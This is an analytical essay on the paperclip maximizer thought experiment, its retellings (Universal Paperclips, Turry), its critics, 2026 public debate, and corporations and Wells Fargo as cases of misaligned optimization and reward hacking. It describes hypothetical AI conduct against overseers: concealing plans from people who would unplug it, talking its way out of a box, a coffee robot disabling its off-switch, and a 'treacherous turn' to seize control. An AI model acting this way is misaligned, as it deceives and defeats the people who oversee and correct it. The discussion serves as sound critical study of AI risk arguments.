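Both versions depend on the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky defended to Harris with an imaginary offer. If a powerful being from another dimension promised humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made, people would become extremely good at making them. They would also keep growing food, research better methods and defend the factories, because all of this would lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky claims that an AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans just as effectively, without any flaw in its reasoning.

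The example is a good reply to people who think that a mind with such a stupid goal must itself be stupid, although the people in it are working for the money. Yudkowsky also granted that some minds, including human ones, may change their values as they become smarter, but he denied that every mind must. The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of Yudkowsky's wider argument, accepted at least this much in an exchange on Econlib (2016), agreeing that AIs are not "automatically nice".

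Bostrom went further in 2012 and argued that an AI with a simple goal such as maximizing paperclips would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That is plausible, but even paperclips are not that simple to define. The designers would have to decide whether to count a clip that is too weak to hold paper or one the size of a molecule, and an AI that learned the concept from examples might decide these cases differently.

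The goal was deliberately dull. Yudkowsky remembers answering someone who thought people should not constrain minds smarter than their own, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He had a lot of sympathy for this view, so he needed an outcome that even a very broad-minded observer would find worthless. If an AI filled the galaxy with strange music, such an observer might wonder whether humans were simply failing to appreciate it, but paperclips would not raise that doubt.

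In a separate wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky makes the odd goal dangerous by defining the agent's utility as proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. The trillionth clip is worth as much as the first, so the agent never has enough. It also has a reason to protect existing clips, since a clip that lasts twice as long counts twice as much.

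In the Econlib exchange, Yudkowsky argued that people consist of atoms that such an AI could use, so "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". This is slightly misleading, because a human body contains only about four grams of iron, enough for perhaps four paperclips. The planet is a far better source, and an AI could not take most of its iron without destroying the surface that people live on. People also use land and energy that could go to factories, and they might try to stop the project. In *Superintelligence*, the AI has reason to act against people both to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to itself and its goal.

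The thought experiment therefore supplies the third premise, convergent power-seeking, but offers much less support for the fourth, failed correction. According to Harris, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson replied to the paperclip story that he would just unplug the machine or shoot it. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI would expect this and would not announce its plans to a person holding a gun.

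In 2003, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's "AI-box experiment" as preliminary evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and another member of a mailing list played its gatekeeper. They communicated only by online chat, and Yudkowsky promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 if the AI was still in the box after a couple of hours. The gatekeeper later announced that he had let it out. The experiment shows that a determined person can win such a game, but the gatekeeper had only $10 to lose. Guards with strict rules and a real machine might behave differently, although a superintelligence would also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

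### Why a smaller order might not help

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that asking for a limited number of paperclips might not solve the problem. If the order is for at least one million, the AI can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep making more in case it has miscounted. If the order is for exactly one million, extra clips would spoil the result, but the AI can still recount the clips, inspect each one for defects, and build more computers to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. *Superintelligence 12* tells the same story with only ten paperclips.

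Suppose the AI scores 1 if there are exactly one million good clips and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9999 percent sure it has succeeded. If it stops now, its expected score is 0.999999. Suppose also that each new check finds and corrects half the remaining errors.

| Checks already made | Remaining chance of failure | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 in a billion | 500 billionths |
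| 1 | 500 in a billion | 250 billionths |
| 2 | 250 in a billion | 125 billionths |
| 3 | 125 in a billion | 62.5 billionths |

The gain from each check is half that of the one before but never reaches zero, so an agent whose only goal is to maximize its expected score will always check again rather than stop. Once it has used up the easy checks, it may seek better instruments, then more computers, and eventually the resources that people live on.

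The argument holds only if effort doesn't lower the AI's score. If each check subtracts just 100 billionths of a point, the AI will make three checks and stop, because a fourth would add only 62.5 billionths. Bostrom accepted that a penalty for large effects on the world could change the result, but designers would have to decide what the penalty covers. If it covers electricity and leaves out farmland, the AI has a reason to sacrifice farmland to save electricity, which is the same problem as the forgotten variable.

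The argument also depends on an agent that is never satisfied with "good enough". Designers could instead build one that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, and this agent could stop once it had made the clips. Bostrom replied that it could also choose an extreme plan, since taking over the world to check the clips passes the 95 percent test too. He is right that such a rule permits modest plans without requiring them. But he did not show that an AI would be likely to think of the extreme plan first, and for most jobs the ordinary plan is surely easier to find.

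The third condition, which people tend to overlook, is that the AI must be powerful enough to seize resources at almost no risk. More checking can raise its score by at most one millionth of a point. Suppose it considers seizing a power station to run more computers, and there is a 1 percent chance that people will respond by melting down the clips. That risk would lower its expected score by about 0.01 points, ten thousand times the most it could gain. Unless seizing the power station carries almost no risk, an AI this close to success should be extremely cautious. Bostrom does assume such a powerful AI in his chapter, which is about one with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for it to take complete control. The example is therefore a sound warning about giving limited goals to an AI that nobody can oppose, but it does not show that an AI with a limited goal would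 try to reach that position.

### Toy examples and sudden leaps

Ben Garfinkel questioned much of the argument, including whether an AI would ever get that far ahead. He was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford, and he considered AI safety one of the best causes to work on. But he thought people had committed millions of dollars and many careers to it because of arguments that few skeptics had examined closely. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published their interview with him as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

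His most general complaint was that the classic arguments rely on toy thought experiments and on vague concepts such as "optimisation power", "general intelligence" and "goals", and that it is unclear how much evidence these provide. A defender can fairly reply that the paperclips in Bostrom's "cartoon example" were only an illustration, but must still support the argument they illustrate. Yudkowsky cannot give the same reply, because he told Harris that his claim was true "as a matter of computer science".

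Garfinkel also criticized the argument that because most possible AI designs would be dangerous, the one people build will probably be dangerous. An airplane with 20 windows, each of which can be open or closed, has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements, and only one has every window closed. Nobody concludes that airlines will fly with open windows, because engineers choose the design. Similarly, most ways to arrange the atoms in a room would tear up the furniture, yet few people want this done. The risk depends on whether the process that produces AI systems tends to select safe ones.

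This is a serious problem for the idea of a "randomly rolled" goal, since training is not a random draw. Yudkowsky's best reply is that engineers know how to close a window and check that it is closed, but nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a particular goal. If he is right, developers could select systems that behave well in tests, and those systems could still have the wrong goal. But to support this reply he needs evidence about how training works, which counting possible minds does not provide.

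An AI with a random goal might be less dangerous than the paperclip story suggests. The philosophy draft *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. It finds that such an agent has some tendency to keep its present desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open. It does not find a general tendency to acquire resources or for the agent to preserve itself, and concludes that the result supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly. The finding does not make an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible any safer, because such an AI could use more resources to make more paperclips. This suggests that paperclips were not quite as arbitrary an example as they appeared.

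Garfinkel also pointed out that machine learning systems can recognize faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down exact rules for either task. He asked why they should not learn human preferences the same way. Yudkowsky holds that understanding would not be enough, because a system could "know all there is to know about what is good, and still make paperclips".

The disagreement about speed may matter most. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Garfinkel expected systems to improve at different tasks at different times, so the first AI able to do everything a person can would arrive when many very capable systems already existed. He thought people would probably see smaller versions of the safety problems first and have time to respond. He did not think this solved everything, since governments have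 handled climate change badly even though it is gradual and well understood.

Sebastian Benthall also challenged the sudden leap in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017). He used a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how far it can improve its predictions just by rewriting itself. If so, an AI could not go from running a paperclip factory to controlling the Earth without outside help. But engineers can supply that help by giving a system more data and more computers. By 2018, Yudkowsky said that AI might become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he had once expected. He pointed to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level without redesigning itself.

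Since then AI has advanced through a long series of models from competing companies, which looks much more like Garfinkel's picture than like a single machine that overtakes everyone within days. The argument can still hold under gradual progress, but it needs a different explanation of why people would fail to correct the AI. The Alignment Forum entry describes a society that hands over more and more of its work to machines, until an AI of fairly ordinary general intelligence can take control of the rest with some narrow trick. People would have years to notice the problem, so the explanation must also cover why they would not use that time.

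## The paperclip maximizer in public, 2014 to 2026

Before 2014, the paperclip maximizer was known mostly to philosophers and futurists. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain that July and in the United States that September, and reporters needed a short way to explain a long and difficult book. Chen opened an article that month by suggesting that a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips" might wipe out humanity.

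Chen's machine starts out collecting clips. It realizes that it could get more if it were smarter, so it improves its own algorithm, and before long it is buying clips, stealing them and perhaps turning the Earth into a factory. The story explains convergent power-seeking well in a few lines, and Chen makes clear that the machine needs no evil motives. But Chen also reports Bostrom's warning about an agent that "lacks common sense" and blames the result on "bad programming". A reader could easily conclude that the machine or its programmer was stupid.

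Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter on August 3, 2014, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Later that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014), he told the interviewer Walter Isaacson that an AI assigned to get rid of spam email might conclude that the best way is to get rid of humans. The audience laughed. Musk's example is closer to Midas's wish than to Bostrom's factory, because humans are the source of the spam and killing them is the most thorough way to get rid of it. In the paperclip story, people die because they are in the way.

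### Thank-you notes and strawberries

*The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a long essay on the blog Wait But Why, tells a story about handwriting instead. A startup called Robotica builds Turry, an AI with a mechanical arm that writes thank-you notes for businesses. Its instructions are to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving. When the engineers ask what would help, Turry requests more examples of everyday language, and they break their own rule by connecting it to the internet for an hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry goes on to convert the planet into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of itself.

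Turry is a paperclip maximizer with a better backstory, in which the product is believable and the engineers lose control at a definite moment. They miss that moment because Turry improves so quickly. Urban pictured intelligence as a staircase on which a machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one, but perhaps only hours per step once it was two steps above humans. The engineers therefore think they have a slightly better handwriting machine when it is already far more intelligent than they are. If AI improves as gradually as Garfinkel expected, Robotica would have had weaker versions of Turry to learn from first.

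In 2017 Musk gave Vanity Fair another version, about an AI that picks strawberries and keeps improving itself until it sets out to turn the whole world into strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang soon used this example to criticize Silicon Valley's own companies. After the boardroom fight at OpenAI in late 2023, O'Reilly's *Strawberry Fields Forever* quoted a retelling in which the AI decides to destroy civilization to maximize its output.

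Replacing paperclips with thank-you notes or strawberries avoids the complaint that nobody would ask a superintelligence for paperclips, but it makes the story easier to take literally. Paperclips are such a silly goal that most listeners can tell they are a placeholder. Farmers would actually like to buy a robot that picks strawberries, so a listener may take that story for a warning about farm robots, which hardly anyone is worried about.

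The novelist Deni Ellis Béchard imagined an AI that pursues a goal most people would endorse and still produces an outcome few would choose. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, Béchard describes pausing over Bostrom's paperclip passage and wondering what an AI that did share human values might create. In the resulting novel, an AI puts every person on Earth alone in a room for their own protection and builds each of them a private reality based on their desires.

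### *Universal Paperclips*

The most effective retelling was the game *Universal Paperclips*. Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, began it to teach himself JavaScript. He expected it to take a weekend, spent nine months on it, and released it free on the web on October 9, 2017. It is a clicker game, in which the player presses a button to raise a number and then buys upgrades that raise it automatically. *The unclicked life is not worth living* (Wordshore, 2019) quotes Lantz telling The New Yorker that people consider such games "gutter culture" and that they are addictive "like slot machines".

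In the first stage, the player is an AI that runs a paperclip business. One click turns a little wire into one clip. The player sets the price, buys wire, pays for machines that make clips automatically, and later plays the stock market, which brings in money far faster than selling clips. The AI's human supervisors grant it a unit of "trust" when production reaches 3,000 clips, then 5,000, then 8,000, with each new threshold the sum of the previous two. The player spends trust on processors and memory, which make new projects possible.

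The thresholds soon grow too far apart to be much use, and the decisive project requires 100 units of trust. The AI earns most of this trust through good works. It earns 10 units for curing cancer, 12 for bringing about world peace, 15 for solving global warming and 20 for curing male baldness. It can also earn trust by giving its supervisors money. Once it has enough, it releases a fleet of "HypnoDrones" and takes control from humans.

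The game improves most on the thought experiment by explaining why people would let the machine become so powerful, which the short version of the paperclip story does not do. They let it because it has been extremely helpful, and it has been helpful because that was the quickest way to get more clips. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough not to need to. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review published by Rhizome, quotes a late-night text from the reviewer's friend that read "I can cure cancer soon". In the game, the cure's only value is the ten units of trust it earns.

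In the second stage, the screen replaces the player's money with the Earth's six octillion grams (6 × 10²⁷) of matter. The player builds drones to harvest the matter and turn it into wire, factories to turn the wire into clips, and solar farms to power everything. How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming* notes that when the matter is gone, the "Make Paperclip" button is still there, greyed out. The player then takes the factories apart and uses the last stored energy to launch a probe that can copy itself.

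The third stage takes place in space. The player divides a limited number of points among the probes' abilities, such as speed, exploration, self-copying and protection from hazards. A counter shows the share of the universe explored to twelve decimal places, and it still reads zero long after humanity has gone. The game ends at 30 septendecillion clips (3 × 10⁵⁵), when no matter is left in the universe. If each clip weighs one gram, about one in every 5 × 10²⁷ was made from the Earth.

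Some of the probes stop trying to make paperclips, which the game calls "value drift", and the drifters multiply until the player has to fight them. The AI now has an alignment problem of its own. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun argues that something like this would happen to a real paperclip civilization unless a central authority prevented it. A machine that spent slightly more energy on copying itself and slightly less on clips would leave more copies, so over time clip-making would become a leftover habit.

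Arun, a computer scientist, also suspects that such a world would be "surprisingly rich", with science, exploration and perhaps friendship and art among the machines. Yudkowsky chose paperclips so that even a broad-minded observer would find the outcome worthless. Arun's reply is somewhat persuasive if the maximizer needs many independent minds to do its work. But a maximizer that foresaw the drift would have good reason to build machines that could not drift, and those machines might have no use for art.

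### How the game changes its players

The Rhizome reviewer observed that players have to retrain themselves early on to care about clips more than money. They learn this mostly from the game's rules. Every upgrade raises production or the AI's ability to raise it, and a new one usually appears when growth begins to slow. The game shows no pictures of the people affected. After an hour or so, spending resources on anything other than making clips feels like a mistake.

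Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, argues that clicker games teach this way of thinking because they put the player in the role of a computer. Schmalzer compares the effect to the "machine zone", the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's term for the trance of slot-machine gamblers. Lantz hoped that players would also think about what was happening to them. In an interview quoted in the *2017* chapter of *50 Years of Text Games*, he asked what it means to feel "completely and utterly beholden" to a goal that came from someone else, yet be ready to die for it.

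Playing the game makes the orthogonality thesis easier to believe than an argument does, because the player has just spent an evening intelligently pursuing a pointless goal. The game isn't evidence about AI, though. Players want paperclips because they want to enjoy the game, and they close the browser tab when it stops being fun. The rules also guarantee the takeover, because the HypnoDrones always work, so the game can't show how likely people would be to stop a real system.

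According to *On mouse clicks and paperclips* (2018), Wired reported that the game had around 450,000 players at launch, most of whom finished it, and Lantz counted about 1.2 million by the following spring. *50 Years of Text Games* gives a figure of two million.

Lantz had the player act as the maximizer but left them to work out what that meant, and reviewers drew very different lessons from the game. Business Insider's *This addictive free paperclip game is also a terrifying lesson* concluded that automation will make people unnecessary. Its reviewer had made over 700 million paperclips in three hours and felt that "I've done nothing at all". The Rhizome reviewer, like others before, saw "a horror story about accumulation". A writer for Vice described a friend who choked up as he ran out of universe to turn into paperclips and asked the writer to hold his hand. Vice's *This Game About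 Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* did connect the game to Bostrom, and one reader of the newsletter Slow Boring called the thought experiment and the game "the real revelation on AI safety".

The Rhizome reviewer also objected that an AI able to take over the world would be intelligent enough to see humanity as a valuable resource, and so would keep people around. That might be true for a while, but only as long as people were more useful to the AI than whatever else it could make from the same land and energy. The AI would also decide what to use them for.

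### Ridicule and rebuttal

Much of the mockery was about the paperclips themselves. RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) placed the maximizer among "the most extreme sci-fi speculations", next to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The description is fair, but it doesn't identify which premise is wrong. Replacing the paperclips with something sensible, as Urban and Musk did, would not change the strength of the argument.

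Other critics ridiculed the people who told the story. Document Journal's *The existential paranoia fueling Elon Musk's fear of AI* (2018) said that the story "sounds quite a lot like capitalism as a whole" and that privileged people who fear an AI rebellion imagine it in terms that "mirror their own ideologies". That may explain why the story appeals to technology executives, but it doesn't show whether the story is right, because people can believe something true for self-interested or embarrassing reasons.

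In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. Intelligence is an adaptation, they argued, and it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". In their view, AI has no need of the survival instinct that evolution gave animals, because it never went through natural selection. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight for dominance.

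LeCun and Zador are right, or nearly right, about all of this, but their essay doesn't rebut the paperclip maximizer argument. They discuss HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defense network in *The Terminator*, but not paperclips. They also write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", which is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's machine has no drive to dominate either; it takes control because that lets it make more paperclips.

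Russell made this point with a simple model of his coffee-fetching robot when LeCun posted the essay on Facebook. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a human might switch it off, and it can press a button that switches off the human. If the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time when it leaves the human alone and 100 percent when it presses the button. Its best policy is therefore to press the button, even though the model includes no hatred or survival instinct.

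Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, which is a valid objection to the third premise. If pressing the button carries a 5 percent risk of a response that stops the robot, its chance of success falls to 95 percent and it should leave the human alone. Russell had shown that a machine can have a motive for resisting people without having emotions, but Zador showed that this motive may be too weak to act on. Whether the machine acts on it then depends on how strong it is compared with the people around it.

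LeCun's other replies disputed the premises that people would give a machine the wrong goal and then fail to correct it. He thought someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that people could update the objective when problems appeared. If all else failed, they could build a second machine designed only to defeat the first. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell asked why it had stopped. Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which was the mistake LeCun considered too stupid to make. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it.

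Both had a point. At Facebook, as at YouTube, capable people had chosen a bad objective and then corrected it. But Facebook's ranking system did not understand that the company was about to change its objective, and could not have prevented the change. A case in which the system could have resisted correction but did not would better support LeCun's confidence.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals must be weak, since orangutans do not try to dominate. Orangutans do show that a fairly intelligent creature can live without seeking power, but they are a poor guide to a machine with an unlimited goal, because power over other orangutans would bring an orangutan little that it wants. LeCun later told the Financial Times, according to Business Insider, that fears of extinction were "preposterous" and that films like *The Terminator* had conditioned people to have them. Pinker agreed about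 the films and also argued that a truly clever machine would not be stupid enough to misunderstand its instructions.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, challenged the third premise in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She described the "famous example" of paper clips, in which a system given a goal develops subgoals of preserving itself and accumulating resources. Humans do not work like that, she said, and someone she asks for a cup of coffee does not start collecting all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. She added that nobody worries that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, will try to avoid being shut off so that it can finish a video.

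Her example is good evidence against the claim that every goal leads to a power grab, but weaker evidence against the claim that most goals do when an agent pursues them far enough. A person fetching coffee has a small goal, cares about many other things, and has no chance of controlling the world's resources. Ambitious people with large goals do collect money and influence. Sora, as Mitchell describes it, doesn't fit the first premise, because it makes a video without pursuing any further goal.

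The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further in the same article. He holds that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a living body, which falls apart unless the system constantly maintains it. On this view, self-preservation must be the core goal, not a subgoal. He may be right about caring, but Bostrom's argument requires only a system that chooses actions according to their results. Mitchell herself said that AI systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

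### Autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned, accusing it and its competitors of irresponsibility. His resignation set off weeks of argument about extinction. On September 12, IFLScience published its paperclip explainer, whose subheading correctly gave the main point, that an AI "doesn't have to be evil" to destroy everyone. The same day, *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες* ("A super-intelligent AI that just wants to make paperclips"; Amprazis, 2026) introduced the story to Greek readers.

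The Associated Press explainer on ABC News quotes Coxon as writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". He was unintentionally explaining why journalists still needed a story more than twenty years old. The general argument is hard to picture, and a realistic scenario invites people to dispute its details. The paperclip story is easy to picture, although many people refuse to take it seriously.

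That September, the journalist Carl Franzen gave a more hopeful answer in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), arguing that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. The orthogonality thesis was meant to challenge this belief, and Franzen needs to explain why skill at planning would bring that value with it. His second argument is stronger. Even if such an AI did threaten people, he argued, they would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. This challenges the premise that attempts at correction would fail, but it would hold only if those other AIs were themselves reliable.

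In October, Larson's essay in Engelsberg Ideas placed the maximizer in a long line of thought experiments. Larson says thought experiments matter so much in the philosophy of mind because observation alone can hardly settle the field's central problem. One of his examples is from Leibniz, who in 1714 imagined a thinking machine so large that a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing other parts, and nothing to explain a perception. Another is from Einstein, who at 16 imagined himself chasing a beam of light.

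Larson's conclusion that such stories reveal more about human intuitions than about AI fits Leibniz's mill better than Einstein's beam of light. Leibniz's example relies on the visitor's feeling that a perception could not be made of moving parts, and people who lack that feeling can disagree. Einstein's daydream eventually led to a theory that physicists could test. The paperclip story partly resembles each. Whether a superintelligence could overpower humanity is still largely a matter of intuition, but researchers can test whether trained systems learn the wrong goal or try to avoid being shut down.

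Politicians preferred other images. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported on September 2 that US Vice President JD Vance had told a Christian podcaster there was "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Two weeks later he said he found it weird that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and that it felt like "a bit of a trojan horse" (quoted in Rupar, 2026). Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reported that he said Americans "should not be scared".

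JD Vance's line about Frankenstein was the most widely repeated. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) and Skai.gr's *Τζέι Ντι Βανς σε εταιρείες για ΑΙ* (2026) both used it in their headlines, the Greek version reading "if you are building Frankenstein, stop". Andersen's *Bygger ni Frankenstein* (2026) told Swedish readers that Vance wanted developers themselves to press the stop button if development became dangerous. At the same time, UN secretary-general António Guterres was calling for global standards and ways to catch risks before they became hard to manage.

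Vance's remark is about who should act if the four premises are true, and it contradicts none of them. It rests on the assumptions that the builders would recognize the danger in time, that they could still stop, and that stopping would be enough. But a company that stops by itself leaves its competitors free to continue. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treated the remark as positioning, a half-skeptical act for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

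No politician quoted in this coverage named the paperclip maximizer. Franzen noted that President Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, were also dismissing fears of losing control. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, and his creature turns violent after he abandons it. Vance's reference to Frankenstein brings back the idea of a resentful creation, which Bostrom had tried to remove from the discussion.

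### Four common distortions

The paperclips in the story are only a stand-in, so a reader can reject the forecast that AI will turn us into paperclips and still accept all four premises. But many people take the story as a prediction about paperclips. The headline of Larson's essay is "Will AI really turn us into paperclips?", and almost any reader will answer no.

Others assume that the machine must be stupid. In a discussion among readers of the newsletter Understanding AI, one pointed out that humans also use great ability for pointless ends, as when a drug addict pulls off a complex burglary and spends the next week getting high. Another answered that the paperclip argument relies on an AI "so dumb" that it misunderstands its task. The addict example is closer to what Bostrom meant, because a burglar who plans well knows what other people would prefer.

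The evil machine is the oldest of the four, and people mention it even when the speaker hasn't. Musk's example was a spam filter whose only goal is an empty inbox, but IBTimes UK went straight on to compare his fears to Skynet and to the Cylons, the robots that try to exterminate humanity in *Battlestar Galactica*.

The last distortion presents the danger as a badly worded prompt, as Live Science did when it introduced the excerpt from Walsh. A longer version of the headline describes a "catastrophic misalignment between human prompts and ruthless artificial intelligence", which also suggests that the machine is evil.

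## Corporations as misaligned optimizers, from 2017

In December 2017, two months after *Universal Paperclips* came out, two science fiction writers argued that paperclip maximizers already existed in the form of companies. This version has an advantage over stories about genies or superintelligences because nearly everyone has dealt with a company, such as a bank.

### Two essays

In a keynote published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the British novelist Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that artificial intelligence had arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". In 1844, a British law let people register a company as a separate legal person for a fee. Stross argued that a company has goals and acts on them, and that it can replace any of the people in it, even the chief executive, much as a body replaces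 its cells.

Companies have different goals, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, but they all need revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. Stross called this instrumental convergence. The term fits, though the mechanism is partly different. Bostrom's AI works out that resources would be useful, while companies don't all have to work this out, because those that neglect revenue disappear.

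Stross's longest example is the car industry. He said it forms a paperclip-maximizing ecosystem with oil, road building and insurance, in which accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. He said regulation had made cars much safer since the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were optional. But he complained that regulation often fails, because regulators come from the industries they oversee or because the rules arrive too late. The European rule on website cookies, for example, came in 2011, and he thought it would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996.

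Stross credited sources for details of his talk but not for its main comparison. He took a definition of the corporation from the 18th-century legal writer Stewart Kyd, via Wikipedia, and a remark about the value of history from the novelist Ken MacLeod. Boing Boing (2017) reported on the talk and presented the idea that companies are "slow AIs" as one that Stross, Chiang and the article's writer shared.

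In the BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) started from Musk's strawberry-picking AI. He had found it odd that such machines could solve problems no human could, but lacked most adults' ability to step back and ask whether their plan is a good idea. He called this ability "insight", and then realized that corporations lack it too. The people who run them presumably have insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it.

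Chiang argued that technology billionaires fear a superintelligence that stops at nothing because that was their own attitude, and so they "have unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He credited the critic Fredric Jameson with popularizing the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism, and added that Silicon Valley imagines the world ending through a form of unchecked capitalism. He wanted companies to rethink how they practice capitalism, not to abandon it.

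Chiang also wrote that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. The orthogonality thesis implies otherwise, and the corporations he describes help to show why. They employ many people who can see the harm, but this changes little when the company rewards something else.

### Why rewards have gaps

Economists had studied the underlying problem for decades. A principal, such as an employer, wants something done, and an agent does it in return for a reward. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared this relationship with the one between designers and their AI systems. In theory, a complete contract could set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, which would give the agent full incentive to do what the principal wanted.

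In practice, nobody can write a complete contract. People can't foresee every situation, describing them all would cost too much, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't check. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas. An AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its actions, has gaps for similar reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call wrongly specified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This supports the second premise better than the Midas story does, because it doesn't require anyone to make a foolish wish.

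The gaps do particular harm when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the example of a teacher who is paid for test results. The teacher will spend more time on test practice and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving.

Suppose the teacher spends *t* hours a week on test practice and *c* hours on everything else, and the students' benefit is √*t* + √*c*, so each extra hour on either helps less than the one before. The school can measure only √*t*. Suppose also that the teacher works longer when offered a bonus.

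| Bonus for test results | Test practice (*t*) | Other teaching (*c*) | Test results | Benefit to students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Small | 11 | 7 | 3.32 | 5.96 |
| Large | 19 | 1 | 4.36 | 5.36 |

The large bonus leads to four extra hours of work and raises test results by more than half, yet the students are worse off than with no bonus. The small bonus is best here, but a flat salary would have been better if the small bonus had produced no extra work. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers should consider how rewarding measured work affects unmeasured work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of a self-driving car may likewise need to reward speed less strongly than they could. Otherwise the car may neglect cooperation with other drivers, which is much harder to score.

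Employers nevertheless hire people on incomplete contracts every day, usually without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by imagining a worker whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room. The worker walks around a vase that is in the way, even though the contract never mentions vases. Law and custom supply what the contract leaves out, and the worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot with the same contract as its reward function would ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will also need a way to consult rules and norms outside their reward functions.

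### The Wells Fargo quotas

The American bank Wells Fargo shows what can happen when a strong reward outweighs law and custom. From 1998 it increasingly relied on selling more products to existing customers. Its 2012 values statement promised to start with "what the customer needs", according to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. But managers set large sales quotas for branch employees, often with little regard for those needs.

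In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, published the bank's own estimate of the result in a *Consent Order*. The bank estimated that between May 2011 and July 2015 its employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorized.

Their method is a good example of reward hacking. The bank paid incentives for new accounts that had money in them soon after opening, which should have excluded empty ones. Employees got around this by moving money from a customer's real account into the fake one just long enough to earn the credit, a practice known inside the bank as "simulated funding". According to the Justice Department, employees also changed customers' contact details, partly to keep the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them. Those surveys might have exposed the fake accounts.

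The bank collected only about $2 million in fees from the suspect deposit accounts and $403,145 from the credit cards. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016) lists penalties totaling $185 million, roughly 77 times those fees, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion. The bank also presented its sales figures to investors, and the SEC (2020), which regulates US securities markets, charged it with misleading them about the success of its sales strategy.

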